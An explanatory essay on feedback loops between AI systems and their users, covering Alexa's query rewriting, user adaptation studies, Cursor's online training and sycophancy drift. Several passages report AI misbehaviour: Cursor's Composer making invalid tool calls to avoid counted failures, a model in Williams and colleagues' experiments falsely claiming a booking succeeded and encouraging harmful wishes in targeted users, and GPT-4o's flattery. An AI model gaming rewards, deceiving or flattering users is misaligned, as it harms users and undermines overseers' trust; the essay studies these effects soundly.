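The software filled the table using three months of logs from millions of customers, and updated it daily. It divided the logs into sessions, in which each request came within 45 seconds of the one before, and grouped requests that Alexa interpreted the same way. A session counted as a failure if the customer told Alexa to stop, or gave up after Alexa couldn't carry out the request. Every other session counted as a success.

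Together, the sessions form an *absorbing Markov chain*. A Markov chain is a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each of the others. Here the states are interpretations of requests, and the probabilities come from counting what customers did next. Success and failure are absorbing states, which means that the chain stops there. For a request *s* and a possible replacement *t*, the software calculates

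$$\text{score}(t)=P(\text{success}\mid t)\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}P_n(t\mid s)$$

where $P_n(t\mid s)$ is the probability that a customer who starts with *s* is saying *t* exactly *n* requests later. A replacement therefore scores well if it usually works and if many customers who said *s* moved on to it themselves. The software adopts the replacement with the highest score, provided that this is higher than the rate at which *s* succeeds without one.

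Human annotators checked 5,679 of the rewrites and judged 93.4% of them accurate. A neural network that learned from individual pairs of failed and successful requests was right 55.2% of the time, partly because it could not recognise requests that already worked and should be left alone. In an A/B test, which compares customers who have a new feature with customers who don't, rewriting cut failed requests by more than 30% over two weeks. Three months after the release, 11.8 rewrites did significantly better than the original request for every one that did significantly worse.

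The good rewrites corrected more than mishearings. Alexa could not act on "don't ever play that song again", so the software changed it to "thumbs down this song", a phrase that customers had discovered by trial and error. It also corrected customers who gave the wrong frequency for a radio station. One bad rewrite changed "play carter five by lil wayne" to a request for *Carter Four*. Ponnusamy and colleagues trace such errors to periods when a request usually failed and customers settled for something similar. If the original request later starts to work, the rewrite prevents customers from getting what they asked for.

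### How a good rewrite can remove itself

Suppose Alexa often mishears "play team", a request for a song by Lorde, as "play theme". The misheard request succeeds 10% of the time. Half the time, the customer rephrases it as "play team by Lorde", which succeeds 90% of the time. Replacing the misheard request with this rephrasing scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, while leaving it alone scores 0.10, so the software adopts the replacement.

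From then on, a customer whom Alexa mishears usually gets the right song. But the log records only "play theme" followed by a success, because the software leaves its own rewrite out of the chain. If customers still rephrase after the same share of failures as before, the next calculation looks very different:

| After "play theme" | Before the rewrite | With the rewrite running |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate success | 10% | 90% |
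| Customer rephrases | 50% | about 6% |
| Customer gives up | 40% | about 4% |
| Score of "play team by Lorde" | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Decision | Adopt the rewrite | Drop the rewrite |

The software classifies "play theme" as a request that works and drops the rewrite. Customers then get the wrong song again and rephrase, and their rephrasing is evidence for adopting the rewrite again.

The switch would take time, because each update also uses older data. Suppose it weighs the last 90 days equally and the request is equally common every day. After the rewrite has run for *d* days, "play theme" appears to succeed at a rate of 0.10 + 0.80*d*/90, while the rewrite's score is 0.45 − 0.40*d*/90. The two are equal after about 26 days. The software then drops the rewrite, and the successes from those 26 days stay in the data and keep it from returning for another 64 days. Customers would therefore benefit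 from a very good rewrite for less than a third of the time. A two-week test would end before the software first dropped the rewrite.

*Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) describes this oscillation, using the same song. The oscillation resembles the forecast in the theory of repeated retraining that alternates forever because each prediction changes the outcome. It can happen even if customers learn nothing, as long as they stop correcting Alexa once it gets the request right.

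Fixing this by recording the rewrite as if the customer had said it causes the opposite error, according to the 2022 paper. Suppose "play la da dee" usually works, but the software wrongly rewrites it as "play lady". Customers then have to try again with "play la da dee by cody simpson". The log now shows the original request followed by "play lady" and then another attempt, so the original request appears to need rewriting. The software keeps using the bad rewrite and may recover slowly or not at all.

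### Keeping requests and rewrites apart

The engineers' remedy was to keep both the request and the rewrite in the chain, and to let evidence about each rewrite determine how much it counts. Take a request *i*, Alexa's rewrite *k*, and the customer's next request *j*. The new chain has three links between them:

- From *i* to *k*, with weight α, the estimated probability that rewriting *i* as *k* works better than leaving it alone.
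- From *k* to *j*, with weight β = α^ρ, where ρ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar *k* and *j* are in spelling and sound.
- From *i* straight to *j*, with weight γ = 1 − αβ, which leaves the rewrite out.

The similarity ρ matters because someone who follows a rewrite with a very similar request is probably still after the same thing. With ρ at 0.5, a rewrite that is 95% likely to be an improvement gets α = 0.95, β = 0.97 and γ = 0.07, so nearly all the weight goes through the rewrite. If it is only 20% likely to be an improvement, the weights are 0.20, 0.45 and 0.91, and the chain mostly bypasses it. (The software rescales the weights into probabilities afterwards.)

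To estimate α, the software compares exchanges in which Alexa rewrote the request with exchanges in which it did not, using another model's judgement of how well each one went. This should stop the oscillation. In the Lorde example, the 10% and the 90% now belong to separate groups, so a long run of successes with the rewrite no longer makes the original request look better.

On a set of labelled rewrites, the new method raised the area under the precision-recall curve by 27.45%. This measure combines the share of chosen rewrites that are good with the share of good rewrites the system finds. As the engineers kept retraining both versions on new feedback, the old one got worse and the new one got better. In a later A/B test, which ran for nearly six weeks in six languages, customers had between 22.73% (German) and 31.22% (French) fewer failed requests with the new method than with the old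 one. For example, the old system had changed "play tokyo take out" to "play tokyo takedown", while the new one found the piece by Michael Giacchino.

The remedy still depends on the model that judges the exchanges, so any mistakes in that model's judgement affect the results. The remedy also needs plenty of data. Ponnusamy and colleagues acknowledge that, for rare requests, the system would follow whichever group of customers is larger. And if a popular rewrite suddenly starts to fail, it might take an equally large volume of complaints to outweigh its past success. Amazon relied on other, more frequently updated safeguards to limit the damage.

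### What is known about the current Alexa

Amazon has since rebuilt the assistant as Alexa+, which runs on language models from Amazon and Anthropic, among others (Fortune, 2025). Hively (2026) reported in October in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* that Alexa+ was free for all Amazon Prime members.

Amazon's description of the architecture as new from the ground up doesn't mention the old table of rewrites, so it is unclear whether any of the table is still in use. Alexa+ does adapt to individual users. It looks for patterns in their requests, sometimes asks them to confirm a preference, and remembers facts they tell it to remember.

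In a talk by Amazon staff, the product lead Sai Rupanagudi said that people had to phrase things a certain way for the old Alexa to respond properly, according to an automatic transcript that Kazuya posted in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Amazon now says that customers can speak to Alexa+ in half-formed thoughts and colloquial expressions.

In the same talk, the engineer Luu Tran said that Amazon had fine-tuned models for Alexa+ using data from customer traffic. If that traffic came from the old Alexa, many of the requests would be in the stiff style that customers had learned to use. Training a model only on these requests would give it few examples of how people talk when they don't expect a machine to misunderstand them. The effect may be small, since the underlying language models were already trained on a great deal of other text.

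It is also harder to fix one misunderstanding in a language model without affecting other requests. An entry in the old table changed only one request. Tran said his team kept adding examples to the model's instructions as they found bugs, until accuracy fell and they had to remove many of the examples. He compared the work to squeezing a balloon, because a fix in one place caused a problem somewhere else.

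### Testing an old model on experienced users

When results improve over several rounds of retraining, the system may have become better at understanding customers, or customers may have learned what to say to it. An A/B test can show that customers do better with a new version than without it, but not how much they have improved at using the system.

In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2022) separated the two by bringing back an old model. Participants worked with an AI agent to collect matching sets of cards in a 3D game. They typed instructions and pressed buttons to praise or criticise the agent as it moved. After each round of games, the researchers retrained the agent on this feedback. Over 11 rounds and 46,573 instructions, the share of instructions the agent carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%.

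The researchers then ran the first and last agents side by side, assigning them to games at random without telling players which one they had. The first agent now carried out 70.4% of instructions correctly, although it hadn't changed, and the last agent carried out 83.6% correctly. So the players accounted for 3.7 of the 16.9 percentage points gained in total, or roughly a fifth.

That estimate rests on human judgements of 800 instructions from the first round and 400 from the later test, which implies a margin of error of roughly four points either way. The players' contribution could have been close to zero or about twice the estimate.

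There is better evidence that the players changed what they asked for. The share of instructions that asked for exactly one card rose from 81.5% to 88.7%, while the share that asked for several fell from 6.5% to 3.7%. Players also mentioned landmarks such as trees and ponds less often. An agent is less likely to go wrong when fetching only one card, so some of the 3.7-point improvement may come from easier requests rather than clearer wording. The instructions stayed at about nine words, whereas the descriptions in the tangram experiments got shorter.

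Other studies with the same kind of control found much less adaptation. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024), people described several tangrams out of a set of ten to a model, which had to select exactly those. After each round, a copy of the original model read the conversations and labelled each choice, without human ratings, based on signs of approval or frustration in what people wrote next. Training on the choices labelled good worked best, raising the share of successful games from 31% to 82% over six rounds. The untrained model, which the researchers brought back in the last round, reached only 33%.

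In *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* (2021), Kojima, Suhr and Artzi reversed the roles in the card game, so that the system gave the instructions and people followed them. Again, the first model did no better with experienced players than it had at the start.

In *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication*, Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues (2019) studied adaptation within a single game. Their model adjusted its weights after every description to learn how one person described four similar photographs. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 93% over six repetitions. When the researchers gave the same recorded descriptions to a copy that never adjusted, its accuracy stayed just above the 25% expected from guessing.

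| Study | First model, first users | First model, later users | Trained model, later users | Users' share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suhr and Artzi | 66.7% | 70.4% | 83.6% | 22% |
| Chen and colleagues | 31% | 33% | 82% | 4% |
| Kojima and colleagues | 44.8% | 45.1% | 79.4% | 1% |
| Hawkins and colleagues | 37% | just above 25% (recorded descriptions) | 93% | None found |

### Why the shares differ

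Much of the difference comes from how far the systems improved. Users contributed 3.7 percentage points in Suhr and Artzi's card game and 2 in Chen and colleagues' tangram game, and these figures are too close to tell apart with samples of this size. But the trained card-game agent added only another 13 points, while the tangram model added 49. If tangram players had also contributed 3.7 points, their share would have been only 7%. A small share can mean that the model started out badly rather than that its users adapted less.

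Users' adaptation also helps only if the system already does some things well. Suhr and Artzi's first agent had learned from 8,790 instructions between people and already got two-thirds of them right, so players could learn what it did well and ask for that more often. The first tangram model had trained on just 25 games between people. Its users wrote shorter messages with a smaller vocabulary in the early rounds, but this didn't help the first model. If a model can't recognize that a shape looks like a bat, there may be no wording that reliably gets the idea across. The players couldn't choose easier targets either, because the game assigned the shapes they had to describe.

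The controls also differ. Hawkins and colleagues tested their fixed model on descriptions that people had written for a model that was improving. Those people had been told that the model was learning how they talked, and they saw it succeed more and more often, so they had little reason to change their wording. They might have changed it if the model had kept failing. Hawkins and colleagues accept that some human adaptation is inevitable and call for tests in which people interact with a model that doesn't adapt. The researchers also found that the few people who changed their descriptions a lot did worse than those who kept to one description.

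Even a live test of the old model can miss some adaptation, because it measures only habits that help with that model. Users may also have learned habits that work only with the latest model, which would raise the trained model's score and be included in the calculated effect of training. In the notation from the start, the experiments measured success for the early *U* with the early *S*, the late *U* with the early *S*, and the late *U* with the late *S*. They did not measure the early *U* with the late *S*, which would have required giving the last model to people who had never played.

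The instructions given by Kojima and colleagues' system became shorter over time and left out useful landmarks more often. Missing details accounted for 8 of 100 faulty instructions at the start and 26 of 100 at the end, though faulty instructions as a whole became much rarer. The researchers suggest that players may have made up for missing details by exploring. The system would then have learned to treat vague instructions as good enough, and new players might have found them harder to follow.

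Players also used the old model only briefly the second time, after rounds of practice with better versions, so they had little time to relearn its weaknesses. None of these four studies kept one group on the first model throughout, which would be necessary to find out how far people can adapt to a system that never improves.

### Training on accepted and rejected code

Cursor, the company behind the code editor, retrains its models on users' behaviour much more often than these researchers did. One of its models, Tab, predicts what a programmer will type next and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept. (RL is reinforcement learning.)

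The post illustrates the idea with a simple reward. The model gets 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and nothing if it makes no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for making a suggestion is

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so it pays to make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also takes the length of the suggestion into account. The calculation that updates the model requires data from the current version, so Cursor has to release each version to users before it can compute the next one. At the time of the post, a cycle took between an hour and a half and two hours.

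The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions users would have rejected. This is valuable because unwanted suggestions are distracting, but it doesn't mean the model had become much better at predicting what programmers wanted.

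It is not always clear what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar training loop for another coding tool. A suggestion counts as rejected if the user makes other edits or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, so a programmer who spends 11 seconds reading a long suggestion is recorded as rejecting it. Programmers who have learned to accept quickly and correct the code afterwards would be recorded as accepting more of the same suggestions.

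Cursor later used a similar approach for its coding agent, Composer. Cursor tests each new version before release to check that nothing important has got worse. Jackson and colleagues describe a problem with the training data similar to Alexa's missing rewrites. Composer sometimes has to call other software, for example to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls in the data and marking them as bad.

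Neither of Cursor's posts reports a measure of how users adapted. The company did run an A/B test for Composer, which partly controls for adaptation. If programmers have become better at writing requests over the past year, both groups have improved, so the difference between them still reflects the change to the model. But the test does not show how much of the longer-term improvement came from the programmers. It also can't detect habits they might develop after months with the new version, such as splitting a job into pieces that Composer handles well.

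Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they compared the new Tab model with the old one. If they compared acceptance rates before and after the change, some of the 28% could come from users who had learned which suggestions to trust or had started writing more predictable code.

Researchers can prevent people from adapting to a model during testing by using a fixed set of questions, as Kleine Buening and colleagues did after training models on recorded conversations. But the training conversations may still contain habits that people learned from an earlier model, and a fixed test doesn't measure how people will respond to the new one.

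A company that retrains its system every few hours could measure how its users adapt, with little extra work, by keeping an old version and occasionally giving it to a small random share of them. It would also need to test the latest version on new users to find out how much that version's success depends on experienced users' habits. Some users would get worse help for a while, which is presumably one reason not to run such tests. But Amazon's revised method for Alexa already needed examples of requests that the system had not rewritten, because without them there was no way to tell whether its rewrites were still helping.

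## How a loop drifts away from what users mean

A developer can bring back an old version of a model to find out how much of an improvement came from changes in its users. But if the developer measures improvement by what users accept, the comparison won't show whether users are getting what they want.

### How to recognise drift

A loop is drifting if apparent agreement holds or rises while success at the original intent falls. Someone has to judge that success independently, without counting the user's approval as evidence. In this invented example, an assistant drafts replies to a shop's customers, and the shop's staff accept or reject them:

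| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts that said what the staff wanted | 70% | 62% |
| Share of those drafts that staff accepted | 95% | 97% |
| Share of the other drafts that staff accepted | 20% | 60% |
| Share of all drafts that staff accepted | 72.5% | 83% |

The developer normally sees only the last row, which looks like progress. To fill in the other rows, researchers could ask some staff to write down what a reply should say before the draft appears, then have someone else compare their notes with the draft. Here, acceptance rose mainly because the share of wrong drafts that staff accepted tripled. Staff may have found that correcting the assistant wasn't worth the trouble, or the drafts may have become more convincing.

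A loop can work poorly without drifting. Two players in a signalling game who are stuck at a success rate of two thirds have settled into a poor way of communicating, but their success isn't falling. In the shop, if acceptance had fallen along with success, the problem would have been an ordinary fault that the developer could see in its own records.

Researchers can also test whether a newcomer's natural phrasing still works by giving the current system and an earlier version to people who have used neither, and letting them ask for things in their own words. If newcomers do worse with the current version while experienced users do as well as ever, the system has come to depend on habits that people have to learn. This test suits a system that many people share, but it would wrongly count a private shorthand like the raccoon emoji as a problem.

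Researchers can also catch problems that nobody could see at the time by asking users, once they know how things turned out, whether they still endorse the result. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs of people acting against their own values in this way in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,500. The true rate is probably higher, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to tell the chatbot.

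### Learning to please

Drift can begin when a system learns which responses earn approval and users learn to accept them. The system's part in this is usually called *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter users when the facts or good judgement call for something else.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports that training on preferences makes sycophancy worse when sycophantic replies make up a larger share of a model's highest-scoring replies than of its replies overall. This can happen even if users don't prefer flattery most of the time. Suppose 20% of a model's replies are flattering, but 30% of its top-rated ones are. Training the model to imitate its top-rated replies raises flattery from 20% to 30%. If another round multiplies the odds of flattery by the same factor, the share rises to about 42%.

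#### Experiments with simulated users

To test how far training on user feedback could go, Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They described the work in the 2024 paper *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

In one scenario, a user asked for help booking a trip, but the booking software failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the assistant admitted it. After training, the assistant claimed the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another scenario, the assistant acted as a therapist, and only 2% of users rewarded it for encouraging harmful wishes, such as a wish to take drugs. It learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged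 them, but still gave everyone else appropriate advice. The change would be hard to see in an average over all users.

Williams and colleagues' remedies only partly helped. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but still steered users away from making them. Mixing in safety training data, even as 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful advice in the therapy scenario, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests, which could have given a developer false confidence.

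These experiments show that the mechanism can work, but not how often it does. The researchers chose scenarios in which the best-rated behaviour was often harmful. They also used simulated users who didn't learn to accept bad replies over time, so only the system adapted.

#### The GPT-4o rollback

A milder version happened in a real product after OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

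The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update based on the users' ratings. After watching how people used the model for two days, OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, 28 April.

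In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would bring its training closer to judging responses by whether users later endorse them.

The case fits the definition of drift fairly well, but OpenAI measured only half of it, the agreement shown in the ratings. The company used its own judgement to conclude that the replies served users worse, and its account gives no figures for whether people got what they had asked for. Users had only a few days with the new version, so the episode provides little evidence about whether they would have come to accept it. OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it was watching when it decided to act, so feedback may have helped to correct the problem as well as cause it.

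#### How people respond to flattery

Later experiments have tested how sycophancy affects users. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic one ended up about one point more convinced that they were in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to the other one. They also rated its replies 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

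In *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported three experiments with 2,405 participants in all. Participants preferred the chatbot that gave them worse advice by the researchers' standard. A company that trained its model on their ratings would make it more sycophantic. But each person had only one session, so the experiments can't show whether people become easier to please over months.

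Sharma and colleagues also found a similar pattern in conversations that Claude's users had chosen to rate. They flagged those in which Claude might distort someone's beliefs, make value judgements for them or take over personal decisions. These conversations got thumbs-up ratings more often than the average conversation. They also became more common in this data between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues note that the mix of people giving feedback may have changed.

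#### Does approval create sycophancy?

The main objection is that models are sycophantic before anyone trains them on preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. OLMo 3 is the most favourable of the three to the usual explanation, because it was the only one whose scores rose on every test during preference training:

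| Sycophantic behaviour | Base model | After training on example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Agreeing with the user's opinions | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Being too affirming in personal advice | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

Even here, preference training added only two to four percentage points. The biggest later rise was in agreement with opinions, and it came in the last stage, which rewarded answers that software could check. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points.

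Earlier evidence of sycophancy in base models is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one group found sycophancy in such models, but that the result did not replicate on OpenAI's base models.

Users' preferences also favour agreement less than critics often assume. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human choices between replies. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies to their own questions, they preferred the more agreeable reply in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. The rest were ties. The gap was often largest when the user was right, in which case agreeing isn't sycophantic.

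However, when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap reached 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, whose organisers recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. Chatbot Arena's votes are more like ChatGPT's thumbs-ups, because the voters are judging replies to their own messages.

Together, these results suggest that approval mostly amplifies a tendency the model already has. A developer could therefore stop using thumbs-ups and still have a sycophantic model. The results don't rule out a stronger effect in a loop, where each version learns from ratings of the last, because Yang and colleagues' models learned from fixed collections of preferences.

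Approval-seeking can also increase without retraining. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points on average across 14 models. An assistant with memory builds up this kind of profile as people use it. Conversations from a different person also raised inappropriate agreement, so matching the user's own views can't fully explain the increase.

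### Narrowing what people ask for

A loop can also drift when users stop asking for what fails. The data then contain fewer signs of the failure, and the system seems to improve. Suppose 100 people want summaries in prose and 100 want them as tables. The system gets prose right 90% of the time and tables 30% of the time, and it never changes. Half of the people whose request fails in one month don't ask again. With these invented figures, the records would look like this:

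| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 200 | 160 | 132.5 |
| Share of requests that succeed | 60% | 66% | 71% |
| Share of requests that are for tables | 50% | 41% | 32% |
| Share of the original 200 people who get what they want | 60% | 53% | 47% |

The success rate in the system's records rises by 11 points while the share of people it serves falls by 13. A developer who retrains on the third month's requests would also conclude that people aren't very interested in tables. The same thing can happen even if nobody leaves, if people ask for something easier instead, as Alexa's customers did when they settled for a current hit.

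#### Words that people take from AI

Users may adopt the system's vocabulary instead of giving up. Their writing then seems to confirm that the system's language matches the way people talk.

The best evidence that AI's words spread to people comes from speech, because a speaker can't paste in a chatbot's text. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues first reported such an effect in 2024, in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. Their July 2026 version covers 737,083 hours of podcasts screened for unscripted conversation. They identified words that ChatGPT favours by having it edit human-written texts. For each word, they built a comparison from other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

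Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above the comparison, with a 95% interval of 22 to 63%. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, found similar signs in talks at machine learning conferences, where words such as "significant" became more frequent. The podcasts are more convincing evidence, though, because speakers often prepare conference talks in writing.

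Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether talking to a chatbot could cause this. The 496 participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that secretly kept to one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud for a future human player. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. The researchers had chosen the chatbot's words at random, so this difference must come from the chatbot. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about its vocabulary.

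The experiment tested native English speakers in a single session, so it can't show how long the habit lasts. In the podcasts, some of the changes reversed. By the last six months of data, "delve" was 15% below the comparison in science and technology podcasts. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI writing, and newer GPT models also favour it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common.

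#### Harmless change and harmful change

None of this is drift in itself. Someone who says "mug" instead of "cup" still gets the same object, and a newcomer who says "cup" will be understood just as well. People have always picked up words from books, broadcasts and each other. "Delve" is also a poor example of a self-reinforcing loop, since both speakers and developers turned away from it.

A borrowed word becomes a problem when it hides a difference in meaning. For example, a user might pick up "flow" from an assistant and use it to ask for shorter sentences, while the assistant interprets it as a request for linking phrases. If many users do this and accept the linking phrases, retraining will strengthen the wrong interpretation. Counting words can't reveal the problem, because the user and the system are using the same one. Researchers would have to ask users what they want changed without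 using the word "flow", or show them several edited versions and let them choose.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Narrowing could affect what people believe as well as what they ask for. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that models learn beliefs from people, repeat them back with apparent authority, and then learn them again from people who have become more confident. A whole population could eventually become stuck on a false belief.

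In their mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 users try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user keeps making noisy observations of it and also consults the AI, which forms its view from the users' views. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the AI's. The group is certain to miss the truth if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$$

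and certain to reach it otherwise.

To see why, suppose there are 100 users and both weights are 0.2. If one user gains one unit of confidence in a mistaken belief, the AI gains 0.2 units. Each of the 100 users then gains 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 units from the AI, or four units in total. After another round trip, the total is 16. The users don't realise that the AI's opinion partly reflects their own, so they count it as new evidence. This feedback quadruples with each round trip, so it eventually outweighs the users' own observations, which arrive at a steady rate. If both weights are 0.05 instead, the feedback shrinks to a quarter of its size with each round trip, and the observations outweigh it.

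With millions of users, the condition is easy to meet if the AI gives each user the same weight however many there are. If it instead averages its users' beliefs, λ₁ is 1/(*N* − 1) and the left side of the condition is λ₂, so lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than their own judgement. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. They also leave out sources of knowledge that don't depend on users, such as fact-checking, which could move the group back towards the truth.

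They then simulated the process with 100 copies of a language model that repeatedly consulted an authority, played by the same model, about a contested topic. On all four topics, the group moved towards one extreme. But the copies received no new evidence and followed instructions about how much to trust the authority, so the result mainly illustrates the theory.

Qiu and colleagues studied real users' messages in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and measured how varied the concepts were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Over about a year, variety on these subjects fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of the three model updates they could study. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two of the results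 were statistically significant.

This is weak evidence for lock-in. An update can change what a model is good at, and people may then bring it different tasks. People can also send less varied messages without holding less varied beliefs, let alone false ones. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why variety fell. They propose randomised experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies. Their model is a good reason to look for lock-in, but the evidence doesn't show that it has happened.

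### Steering the system on purpose

People who know a system is learning from them may act to influence what it learns. Someone might skip a video they would enjoy because they don't want 50 more like it.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, studied this with 750 participants, using a music player they had built. They told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half only that the study was about people's musical preferences. After a warm-up session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing more. In fact, everyone heard songs chosen at random from the same pool, so differences in the songs couldn't explain differences in behaviour.

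People who thought the algorithm tracked likes and dislikes used those buttons for 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who thought it tracked listening time. People who expected recommendations used the buttons for 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. They seem to have given up some listening so the algorithm would have more information.

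Two results are hard to explain if participants were only doing what they thought the researchers wanted. People who had heard only about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less than people who had heard nothing. People who expected recommendations also clicked more on the player's other controls, which no instructions had mentioned. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they tried to influence recommendations in everyday life. Some used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods.

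Steering can help the system, just as people teach better when they exaggerate a demonstration. But it leads to drift when the system mistakes the exaggerated signal for the user's actual preference. Suppose someone would like an occasional cat video but skips them all to avoid a flood. The platform infers that she dislikes cats and stops showing them. She now skips fewer videos, so her feed appears to suit her better, but she doesn't get the occasional cat video she wanted. Even if the platform later stops overreacting to single clicks, her old data will still suggest that she dislikes cats.

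Much less is known about chat assistants. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions among ChatGPT users. Some users blamed sycophancy on training from human feedback, though this explanation made up only about 0.05% of the discussion. Some also thought users had collectively shaped the behavior. These comments show that some people understand the loop, but they don't show that people change their ratings because of it.

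Users also have less reason to steer a chatbot that everyone shares than a music service. One person's thumbs-down hardly affects a model that learns from millions of people, whereas one skipped song may change that person's next recommendation. Memory makes an assistant more like a music service. A user who knows that the assistant remembers might avoid mentioning a passing interest, or might claim to be an expert to get less basic answers. Researchers could adapt Cen and colleagues' experiment by telling some users that an assistant will remember what they say, telling others that it won't, and comparing what the two groups write.

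### When users change their minds

If success is measured only against what the user first intended, a system that helps someone reconsider will appear to fail. Suppose a user asks an assistant for help with an angry resignation letter, talks through the problem and decides to ask for a transfer instead. The assistant may have helped her more than it would have by writing the letter. People also discover what they want by finding out what is possible, as Midjourney users did when they began to ask for colours that earlier versions had handled badly.

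So not every change of goal is drift. Sharma and colleagues distinguish harmful influence from changes in behaviour, and from losing a skill or deferring to someone else's judgement. For example, a person who relies on GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost a skill, but can still get where they want to go. Sharma and colleagues focus on whether people's beliefs are accurate and whether their judgements and actions reflect their own values.

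To apply this to a loop, researchers need to know both what the user wanted at the start and why the goal changed. If the woman asks for a transfer because she has remembered what she likes about her job, she has changed her mind for her own reasons. If she asks because the assistant kept writing bad letters, she has given up. If the assistant persuaded her with a false claim about her employer, her new goal is based on a mistake, even if she is pleased with it.

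Whether users later endorse the influence can help tell these cases apart, but their endorsement is least reliable when the influence has been strongest. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which users seemed to have adopted conspiracy theories or other distorted beliefs that Claude validated. Many acted on these beliefs, for example by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. Most still expressed the beliefs and not regret, so they would probably have told a researcher that the conversations had helped.

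## Who should do the adapting

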